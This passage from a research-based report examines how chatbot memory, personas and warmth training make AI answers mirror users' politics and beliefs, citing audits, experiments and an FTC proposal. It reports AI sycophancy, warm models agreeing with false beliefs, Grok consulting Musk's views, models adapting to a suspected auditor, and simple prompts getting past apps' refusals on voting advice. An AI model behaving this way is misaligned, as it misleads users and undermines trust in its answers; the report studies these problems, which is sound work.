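| Answers rated roughly neutral | 30% | 36% |

A p-value of .07 means that if memory caused no lean toward the user's party, chance would produce a shift at least this large about 7% of the time. By the usual convention, that result is not significant. But the two estimates, 0.08 and 0.10, are almost the same, so the result doesn't show that the mirroring went away after the election. If different people took part each time, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, with a combined p-value below .01. Combining them doesn't correct for faults that the audits share, such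 as a bias in the judges.

The recommendations were not linked to memory. Of the 34 answers that named a candidate, 17 came with memory on and 17 with memory off, and most favoured Democrats. ChatGPT may have become less careful because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense, but CITP can't tell which.

Before the vote, 78% of the voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The safeguards may also have limited mirroring during the campaign, but the small change in the personalization results is little evidence of this.

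At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. It reported conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants before the election and 50% afterwards. If ChatGPT's answers leaned toward the user's party only for these participants, the shift among them would have been about 0.24 standard deviations before the election. That would match Jain and colleagues' finding that political mirroring depends on what the model can infer about the user.

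This is speculative, partly because ChatGPT's answers about what information it has are unreliable. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found in *Personalization in Practice* that 39% of the users who had entered their names in ChatGPT's settings got a reply that it did not have their name.

CITP calls both sets of results preliminary and expects the numbers to change as it refines the methods and data. It is preparing a fuller report with more experiments and audits.

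### Why the effects on advice and on election answers differ

Jain and colleagues' largest results and CITP's are in different units, but they can be roughly compared in standard deviations. A yes/no outcome with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it turns Gemini's 45 points into about 1 standard deviation, Claude's 33 points into 0.7, and GPT 4.1 Mini's 16 points into 0.4. The shifts toward the user's party in the two ChatGPT audits were 0.10 and 0.08 standard deviations.

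An obvious explanation is that questions about users' own conduct invite more flattery than questions about politics. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" wants a verdict on themselves, while someone who asks about Senate candidates is asking about other people. Companies also have more reason to monitor what their products say about elections than about a vegan dinner.

But the type of question can't be the whole explanation, because Jain and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini on both personal advice and political questions. With conversation history alone, the models' sycophancy on personal advice rose by only 2.1 and 4.5 points, respectively, and their political answers didn't shift significantly on average. Effects were large only when the models received both a profile and an instruction to personalize, and neither study tried that combination on political questions.

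A real product may also not use its memory for every answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for past context only when that is likely to help, while the students' profiles went into the input every time. Another field study suggests that this difference matters. In April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues had 800 Americans paste the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, then compared the answers by race, gender and sexual orientation. Most of the differences between groups were not significant. When the researchers used invented user profiles instead, the differences were much larger.

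That study was about demographics rather than opinions, and some differences appeared in the real accounts. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Still, the study is a reason to expect profile experiments to overstate what happens in ordinary accounts, as the Meta researchers suspected of their own benchmark.

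The studies also tested different models. CITP tested ChatGPT in November 2026, long after the release of the models that showed the largest increases in sycophancy on personal advice. GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the personal-advice study, already showed little or no increase. The best way to separate these explanations would be to ask "Was I wrong?" in people's own accounts, with memory on and off.

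CITP's design could also miss much of the mirroring that happens in longer conversations. Each question came without any prior discussion, so the audit measured only what memory adds when the user has revealed nothing in the current conversation. *AI Pandering* reports a test of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models played users with different political personas over several turns, without stating their ideology. The chatbots adjusted their agreement and their confidence in factual claims, and they moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That range doesn't measure how far they moved. The users were also simulated, so nobody knows whether real people would get the same response. The result still suggests that a user's remarks in the current conversation may matter more than what the chatbot has stored.

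### A tenth of a point across millions of users

No individual could detect a shift of 0.1 on a seven-point scale, because two answers to the same question in the same account typically differ by about 0.5 points. The average could come from a slight change in every answer or a full-point change in one answer out of ten, which users would experience quite differently. The 19% and 14% figures show that larger shifts occur in both directions, but random variation accounts for many of them.

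Over many answers, though, a lean in one direction adds up faster than random variation does, as in Ruth's ten sessions. By CITP's figures, the accumulated lean toward a user's party would exceed the accumulated random variation after roughly thirty to fifty political answers. Someone who follows the news through ChatGPT might reach that number in a month or two, but someone who asks about politics twice a year won't.

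The number of people who use chatbots for political information is uncertain. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, estimates that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but reports that in surveys only a small proportion of voters knowingly use them for political information. In the surveys that Princeton CITP cites, the share of adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is worded.

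Even 8% is about 20 million people. If each asked one question with memory on, and CITP's volunteers were typical, about 3.8 million answers would be at least a point closer to the user's party than the answer without memory, and 2.8 million at least a point further away. The net figure of a million is the same small average effect multiplied by a large population, and is not evidence that a million people changed their minds.

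Memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, pulling them 0.19 standard deviations apart before the election. Even if the answers influenced people, much of the effect on the vote totals would cancel out. The more likely harm is that people on both sides see slightly less of the information that might have changed their minds. Neither audit measured whether participants' opinions changed after they read the answers.

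The true effect of personalization could be larger than CITP's estimate because, as CITP notes, ChatGPT can often still see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data when memory is off. Even without that information, a model may guess at who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that when researchers give models standard political questionnaires, some of the political lean they find comes from the model adapting to the person it infers is testing it.

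The lean common to users' answers is much larger than the shift that memory adds. On a set of news questions that Princeton CITP repeated in both audits, the answers averaged 0.93 points toward the Democratic side before the election and 0.92 after it, about nine times the shift from memory. A Republican who turned memory on would still get answers to those questions that the judges placed, on average, on the Democratic side. A Democratic lean doesn't make an answer wrong, because a score of zero means only that the answer favours neither party, and the facts of a news story may favour one of them.

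## Personas and standing instructions that users set themselves

A Republican who dislikes that lean can turn memory off, and he can also write ChatGPT a standing instruction to give conservative arguments more room, much as Ruth told her Wednesday assistant to leave out the liberal side. The user asked for this kind of slant, or at least for something close to it, which isn't true of the slant that memory adds.

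### What users can set

Users can type standing instructions into the settings, pick a ready-made personality, or talk to a custom character that someone else built. All three usually work by adding text to the model's input. ChatGPT's custom instructions apply in every conversation, so a sentence that a user wrote in March still applies in November, even if the topic is different.

Who wrote a persona matters because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own instructions outrank those of developers, which outrank those of users. Someone who builds a character for other people to use inside ChatGPT (a "custom GPT") can count as a developer. If a trade association built one to argue against wage rises and a user asked it for balance, the association's instructions would take precedence wherever the two conflicted.

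Companies can also train a character into the model's parameters, as makers of companion apps may do. Users can choose such a product, but they can't delete its character the way they can delete an instruction.

A persona that exists only as text in the input may fade as a chat goes on. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, cites a 2024 finding that models drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. That finding comes from older models, but it suggests that a standing instruction most affects the first few answers in a chat.

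### Four opinions in ChatGPT's settings

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether a few stated opinions change ChatGPT's answers on other subjects. They wrote four statements for a persona resembling a Republican voter, who puts gun rights first, wants abortion to be illegal, opposes diversity programmes and worries about vaccination. A Democratic persona held the four opposite views. Neither set of statements named a party. A third persona, left blank, served as the baseline. All the answers came from GPT-4o.

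In one version, the researchers typed the statements into the custom instructions box. In the other, they tried to get ChatGPT to store the same views in its memory. Repeating the statements up to ten times stored nothing, so they tried arguing for each view. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages. For the Republican persona, it responded to 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten about vaccination with only counterarguments. It saved those views once the researchers explicitly told it to remember them.

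They then asked each persona eight questions in fresh chats. Two asked for news and scientific developments from March 2025. Three asked for the world's biggest problems and ways to improve America and the world. The rest were about climate change, immigration and voter registration.

ChatGPT's answers differed most between personas when it had to choose what to suggest. With the Republican custom instructions, its ideas for improving the world included church programmes, neighbourhood safety and secure borders. With the Democratic ones, it suggested universal education, renewable energy and support for human rights. None of the personas' statements had mentioned religion, borders or the climate. The answers about the effects of climate change were much alike, and the choice of news stories showed no link to the persona.

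Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words two answers share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in each answer, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the answers use exactly the same words and 0 if they have none in common.

| Answers compared | Improving America | Improving the world | Effects of climate change | Average, all questions |
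|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic instructions and blank | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Democratic memory and blank | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Republican instructions and blank | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Republican memory and blank | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Democratic instructions and memory | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Republican instructions and memory | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

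The Democratic persona's answers were closer to the blank persona's than the Republican persona's were, which the researchers take as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default. They also conclude that memory and custom instructions work in similar ways, but the scores don't support this for the Republican persona. Its memory and custom-instruction versions shared no more words with each other (0.23) than each shared with the Democratic version made the same way (0.24).

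The study is too small to settle much. The researchers asked six of the eight questions only once per persona and setting, so they couldn't tell how much answers to the same persona would vary by chance. When they repeated the news question on another day, most of the stories changed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for border security appearing in an answer about improving the world, but it could easily explain smaller contrasts, such as "debates" in one answer and "tensions" in another. The study is decent evidence that a few stated opinions can affect answers on unrelated subjects, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

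### A friendly tone and wrong answers

A persona can produce mirroring even if it contains no opinions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained GPT-4o, Llama-70b, Llama-8b, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small on the rewritten replies.

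Before and after this training, each model answered questions on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. That presumably describes particular models and conditions, since none of the averages by task reaches 10.)

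The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees with him.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
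| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows with false beliefs come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for a plain question was 6.8 points. So roughly four of the 11 points depend on the user having stated a belief, and only those count as mirroring. The other seven come from mistakes that a warm model makes whatever the user thinks.

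Several checks point to warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

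Choosing a friendly preset doesn't retrain a model, so it is closer to another of the experiments, in which Ibrahim and colleagues left three models unchanged and asked for warmth in the prompt. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b. Overall, the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. A typed request for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but not in every model or on every task. All the models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and companies may train for warmth and accuracy together.

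### Asking to be contradicted

Users can also instruct an assistant to agree with them less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. By a rough keyword count, 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy.

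Some people told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, or gave it the role of a critical professional. Others changed their wording. One said that replacing "You are" with "Be" in the settings made the assistant sound like a robot, which was what he wanted. Another stopped hinting at the answer he expected. For example, he would ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning that he had felt ill after eating one. This may remove mirroring, but also information that a good answer needs, since feeling ill after eating a banana could be a sign of an allergy.

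These reports come from people who believe their methods worked, and nobody compared the chatbot's answers with and without the instructions. Going by the paper's numbering, the user who said his settings now gave him gentle pushback also said he had switched to Grok. Other users felt that the settings made the model less intelligent.

Controlled evidence suggests that such instructions can help somewhat. When Bensal and colleagues tried a prompt warning on Mem0, sycophancy fell but much of it remained. Ghosh and colleagues describe a trial with 94 university students in which a chatbot that asked probing questions led to better research projects and more reflective thinking. But researchers designed that chatbot, and a student using it at home can switch it off if it becomes tiresome.

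An instruction to criticize everything can also make an assistant's verdict nearly as uninformative as automatic praise. Suppose Ruth's assistant now finds fault with 95% of bad business plans and 90% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, its criticism should multiply her odds that a plan is bad by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The particular objections may still be useful because she can check each one.

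According to the Reddit study's summary, Anthropic advises users to use neutral language, check other sources, ask for accuracy, rephrase the question, start a new conversation and talk to someone they trust. Starting a new conversation helps only against what has built up in the old one, because standing instructions and memory profiles carry over to the new chat.

Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several personas side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker, so that no single persona gives the answer. The idea is largely untested with real users. One experiment they review found that a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a panel whose members all agree could be worse than a single flattering persona. Some users will choose such a panel if they can pick the members themselves.

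### What developers say customization may not change

OpenAI anticipated this problem while it was still building the settings. In 2023, its *How should AI systems behave* proposed letting each user customize AI "up to limits defined by society", but warned that taking customization to the extreme would risk "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify" people's existing beliefs. By February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* was promising that users and developers could "fully customize model behavior" within boundaries set by the company's top-level rules.

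The Model Spec has two kinds of default that users can change: guidelines and user-level defaults. Context alone, including the user's history, can override a guideline. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing. A user-level default can be overridden only by an explicit instruction.

thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through the February 2025 version rule by rule. It lists the rules against lying and sycophancy, and the rule to assume an objective point of view, as user-level defaults. If they still are, a stored note that Ruth opposes the wage rise shouldn't slant her answers, because a note isn't an explicit request, but her explicit instruction to leave out the liberal side could.

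The October 2025 version also makes a promise that seems stricter, which is that customization and personalization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level. Taken literally, this would mean that even Ruth's explicit instruction shouldn't override the rule against sycophancy. OpenAI may mean only that features such as presets and memory can't turn the rule off without the user's knowledge, which would fit better with letting users override defaults on purpose. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

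Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly allows users to ask for changes such as blunter feedback, but it counts flattery as a failure to care about their real interests. It does not count arguing one side at a user's request as lying.

### The argument from autonomy

These documents leave users a good deal of freedom, and a simple argument supports giving it to them even if they use it to hear their own opinions.

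1. Adults may choose the sources they learn from, including partisan ones.
2. Setting a persona or a standing instruction is a choice of that kind.
3. An assistant that does what a user has freely chosen does nothing wrong.

It follows that mirroring a user's opinions at her request is not a fault. In the terms used so far, it wouldn't be sycophancy, because she would be the judge of what her real interests warrant.

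The opening premise is hard to deny for adults. Ruth may subscribe to a magazine that shares her politics, and nobody accuses its editors of flattering her in particular. (Children are another matter, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.)

The comparison with a magazine is imperfect because a subscriber knows roughly what slant she is paying for, while a chatbot user may not. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, the personas contained only self-descriptions, entered in a box that asks what else ChatGPT should know about the user, yet ChatGPT gave different personas different advice on how to improve the world. A standing instruction also applies to questions the user hadn't thought of when she wrote it. How much this matters depends on what she asked for.

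Suppose Ruth has to speak against the wage rise at a town meeting and asks an assistant to help argue her side. The argument from autonomy works well here, because she knows the help is one-sided and wants it for a purpose. An assistant that kept interrupting with the case for the wage rise would be doing the job badly. Her request allows it to select arguments that favor her side, but not to invent facts, since a made-up statistic would only embarrass her at the meeting. But if she saves the request as a standing instruction, the assistant will still argue her side three weeks later, when she needs a forecast of whether the new wage will force her to cut shifts.

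Now suppose she has had a bad month and asks for a warmer assistant. She has chosen a tone. If the warm assistant is also more likely to confirm her mistakes, especially when she is sad, she has got something she didn't choose, and the second premise fails. Telling her about this side effect would help, but it may not be enough to save the argument, because the warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly changing how right they felt.

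Some people want the agreement itself. Users in the Reddit study credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and one compared it to the unconditional positive regard that some therapists practise. Their testimony is a good reason not to make every assistant cold, but a weaker reason to accept false statements, because comforting someone doesn't normally require agreeing with them about the facts. However, the warmth experiments changed only the style of the training replies, and the models still made more false statements. Users can't choose warmth without the added false statements unless the company has managed to separate the two.

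The hardest case for the argument is one where mirroring has shaped the user's later choices. Suppose that after Ruth writes her instruction, a series of slanted answers makes her almost certain about the minimum wage, as in the ten-session example. If the company then asks whether she wants to keep the instruction, she will say yes more firmly than before, because she now thinks the other side has nothing to offer. Her consent is real, but it can't show that the instruction was good for her, because the instruction helped produce it.

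In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in general terms that assistants may influence who people want to be and become. They hold that a relationship with an assistant should preserve the user's autonomy. On that view, respect for autonomy can be a reason to limit what a user's settings do.

One reply is that every source shapes the people who use it. Reading the same newspaper for thirty years shapes a reader's taste for it, and we still accept her choice to keep reading it. The influence seems to be a problem only if she couldn't notice and reverse it. Ruth could do both if her assistant sometimes showed her the answer it would have given without her instruction. The case is also partly hypothetical, because the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot grew no more certain than users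 of a neutral one.

The third premise also leaves out the other people Ruth affects when she votes and when she decides how many hours nine people work. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) list the reinforcement of bias among the risks of unlimited personalization and ask who should set the limits. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the principles for assistants should come from fair deliberation across society. OpenAI likewise left the limits to society in its 2023 essay, but for now companies write most of the rules themselves.

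Defenders of autonomy can reasonably reply that a company that overrides Ruth's instruction for her own good has to replace it with something, normally its default answer. Princeton CITP found a Democratic lean in some of ChatGPT's news answers, so a conservative who asks for more conservative arguments may be correcting a slant. An assistant can grant that request by adding the best conservative studies to its answer. Ruth's instruction to leave out the other side is harder to defend in this way, because she could not tell what was missing.

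## Whether people choose chatbots that share their politics

A conservative who thinks his chatbot leans left can also switch to another. Ruth made a similar political choice on Friday, when she kept using a chatbot because she liked its views on labour policy. If many people choose this way, each side will hear its own opinions back, even from chatbots that store nothing about their users. For that to happen, chatbots have to differ in political slant, users have to notice or hear about the difference, and the difference has to affect which chatbot they use.

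### How much the products differ

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a comparison of six models by The Washington Post in June 2026. The newspaper sent the models more than two dozen questions through the API, on subjects such as the death penalty, the electoral college and taxes on the wealthy. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. Answers were limited to 30 words, and personalization was off. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

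The table gives the results for four of the models, as Business Today reported them. The model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
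| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

A user would find Grok and Gemini very different, even though each one's left-only share of answers is 7 points larger than its right-only share. Gemini usually gives both sides' cases in one answer, while Grok often takes the left's side on one question and the right's on another. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right's position, which The Decoder notes is also the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. The percentages fit a set of about 30 questions, so Grok's 7-point gap amounts to only two answers.

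The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. The 30-word limit is a bigger worry because it leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit doesn't force a model to pick one, but it may make the other models seem more one-sided than they are at normal length. A one-sided answer isn't always a fault, because, as The Decoder points out, the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

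Models differ more when someone asks them whom to vote for. IBTimes UK described a test by the research studio Convovo in which Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers about nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It agreed with OpenAI's model in fewer than 10% of the races. The test is worth following up, but it used the API rather than the apps, so it doesn't measure what most users see. Tapan Parikh, who led the research, said simple prompts could get past the apps' initial refusals and produce largely the same recommendations.

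Grok's Republican lean in this test seems to depend on what it finds online. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, whereas OpenAI's model relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. When Parikh switched off web search for 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. OpenAI's model still picked the Democrat in 24. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so hidden instructions may also have affected its choices.

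### Chatbots sold as conservative

Some companies advertise their chatbots' politics. Gab, a right-wing social network, says its chatbot Arya was "built with Christian values and conservative principles". But in the Post's test, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports almost the opposite. Its researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, one with 62 statements to agree or disagree with and one with 16 questions. They asked each question three times and used the most common answer. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on the first quiz, and the second placed it in the furthest-right category, "faith and flag conservative". It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also changed its answer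 on 42.5% of the questions.

The difference between a quiz and a short essay may explain the conflict. A company can probably teach a model to choose "strongly agree" for conservative statements more easily than it can change the arguments the model makes when it writes freely. The Brookings test is also older, so Gab may have changed the model between the two tests.

Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. The articles it cited often had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on that subject and others on topics such as Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Its quiz answers were still liberal, and one quiz placed it in the "outsider left". A conservative who picks Truth Search for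 its politics may therefore get liberal answers, even though the links go to conservative outlets.

### How users learn about a slant

People can recognise a slant when shown an answer and asked about it. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. The New Republic (2026) reports that the raters, including Democrats, thought nearly every major model leaned left. This makes sorting by politics harder in one respect, since a Republican who wants to avoid that lean has few alternatives.

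In everyday use, nobody asks users to rate an answer's slant, and most have no second answer to compare it with. But they can learn a chatbot's reputation from other people. MRC (2026), a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots a pointed question about the military and told its readers that only Grok "broke ranks" with the others' left-leaning answers. One question is poor evidence of a chatbot's slant, but the article could influence which chatbot its readers try.

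A company's politics may have the same effect. The Trump administration has publicly attacked Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Musk promotes Grok as "anti-woke". People who follow this news may feel that Claude or Grok is on their side before they use it. Their impression may also be wrong, as Arya's results suggest.

### Which products people use

Most chatbot users use one of a few general products. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives the following shares of American adults who said in February 2026 that they ever use each product.

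| Chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

The shares of adults who have tried each chatbot add up to 116%, but only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so the average user has tried more than two. Users are therefore unlikely to be completely separated into political camps, but these figures don't show which chatbot people ask about politics.

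Pew's figures aren't divided by party, but they do limit how much sorting Grok alone could produce. Take 100 adults, half of whom lean toward each party, and suppose half of each group uses chatbots. Eight of the 100 use Grok. Now assume the most extreme sorting, in which all eight are Republicans who ask only Grok, while the other 42 users ask only ChatGPT. By the Post's figures, left-only answers would outnumber right-only ones by 77 points for Democrats and by about 55 points for Republicans. The two parties would hear noticeably different things, yet Republicans would still get mostly left-leaning answers. (For voting recommendations like those in the Convovo test, the gap would be much wider.)

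*The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, a newsletter from Anchor Change, offers direct evidence that chatbot choice splits by party among campaign professionals. Its 2026 survey of 68 of them found that Democrats favored Claude and Republicans favored ChatGPT, while almost all Grok users were Republicans. The sample is very small. The percentages are consistent with about 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, so one person can change a party's result by three or four points.

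The split also doesn't match the political slant of the chatbots' answers. ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning answers in the Post's test, yet Republicans in this survey favored it. The tasks people use AI for may matter more. Among the Republicans, 61% used AI to generate images, video or audio, compared with 25% of the Democrats, who were somewhat more likely to use it for research. Colleagues' habits or a company's reputation could also produce such a split. Campaign staff think about politics much more than ordinary voters do, so their choices are a poor guide to what voters would choose.

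### Choosing between a left and a right fact-checker

An experiment can remove these other reasons for choosing. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots on GPT 5.1 to check political headlines. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same for the right. They listed some of the outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but never called the bots liberal or conservative.

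When 293 American adults could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left one. Among conservatives, 64.2% picked the right one, but more than a third picked the left one. The liberal figure may overstate selective exposure, since 75.4% of moderates also picked the left bot, perhaps because they knew or trusted its outlets more. Compared with moderates, liberals were only 13 points more likely to choose it, while conservatives were 40 points less likely.

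This is good evidence that some people will choose a chatbot by its political slant once they can see it. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so in the market, where slant is harder to see and price and usefulness also matter. Participants also had no neutral bot to choose, which matters because Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Post that people in his study preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party. Brookings, however, citing other Stanford researchers, says that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs.

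There are early signs of the same behaviour outside the laboratory. On the social network X, users can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a post. He and colleagues cite preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand suggesting that Republicans there tend to choose Grok.

### Whether a like-minded bot is more convincing

He and colleagues also measured how each bot affected people's trust in the news. In the first experiment, 412 adults rated eight headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then discussed four headlines with one bot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, the 293 participants discussed all eight with their chosen bot. The table shows the average change in trust.

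| Headline and verdict | Used both bots | Chose one bot |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the verdicts whether or not the bot shared their politics. Shared politics made a small difference for true headlines and none that the researchers could detect for false ones. Let $h$ be the distance between a participant's politics and a true headline's, on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, each extra point of perceived distance between participant and bot changed the rise in trust by roughly

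$$0.099 - 0.051h$$

This effect is slightly positive for headlines close to the participant's own politics and about −0.16 when $h$ is 5, so an opposing bot was a little less convincing about true but unwelcome news. The effect is modest compared with an average rise of 0.93.

The study tested only a mild slant, because both bots had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. They chose different outlets and wording, but both usually reached the correct verdict. The left bot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right bot 80% to 86%. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a bot in between, so some of the change may come from having a second chance to answer. The study also measured trust in single headlines minutes later, not lasting change in political opinion.

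Within those limits, choosing a like-minded bot didn't stop people from accepting corrections. The bot's mistakes were the greater risk, because participants tended to believe those too. A conservative who picked the right-leaning bot got a slightly less accurate source and had no second bot to correct its errors.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden slant

One possible response is to make companies tell users when they slant answers. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, proposed a policy statement on the subject. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned that companies that distort their systems' outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be breaking the law against deceptive business practices.

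The argument is that companies market chatbots as tools that try to give the best answer they can, so customers reasonably expect accuracy. A company therefore misleads customers if it deliberately puts another aim first without telling them. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that ordinary errors and hallucinations don't count as misleading because they come from technical limits, not a decision to mislead.

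The proposal would let a company pursue other aims if it discloses them prominently. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), a line buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The disclosure would have to dispel the idea that the system is meant to give the best possible answer, and it would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect.

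The public comment period closed on July 31. In late September, DiResta still called the document a proposed statement in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. Even a final version wouldn't create new legal duties, since a policy statement only explains how the agency intends to apply existing law. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

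Rules like these wouldn't stop people from openly choosing chatbots that share their politics. The summary in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. Gab already advertises Arya's conservative principles. It might have to do so more prominently, but it could keep selling the product to people who want them. Clear labels could even make such choices more common, because users would no longer have to work out a chatbot's slant for themselves.

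The required wording might put some of them off, though. Someone who believes that conservative answers are the accurate ones wants a chatbot that is both conservative and right, and may not want one that admits to putting something ahead of accuracy. For the same reason, a partisan company would probably insist that it is just telling the truth. The law firm ZwillGen criticises the proposal for assuming that an objective "best" answer exists. That assumption is reasonable for the boiling point of water, but much less so for whether Ruth's state should raise the minimum wage.

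Enforcement could also be uneven. A New Republic opinion article hostile to the proposal points out that the statement mentions Musk's company xAI only once, in a footnote about how companies advertise accuracy. Yet reporters had found xAI's Grok 4 searching for Musk's views before it answered controversial questions. If regulators act only against slants they dislike, users won't learn about the others.

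The proposal might also cover mirroring, though its political framing obscures this. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to please each user, even when that made it less accurate, would also be putting another aim ahead of accuracy. But the statement's examples concern ideology and legal risk, and the proposal would be harder to apply to a company that rewarded user satisfaction without intending to make its chatbot less accurate.

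### Different politics, same chatbot

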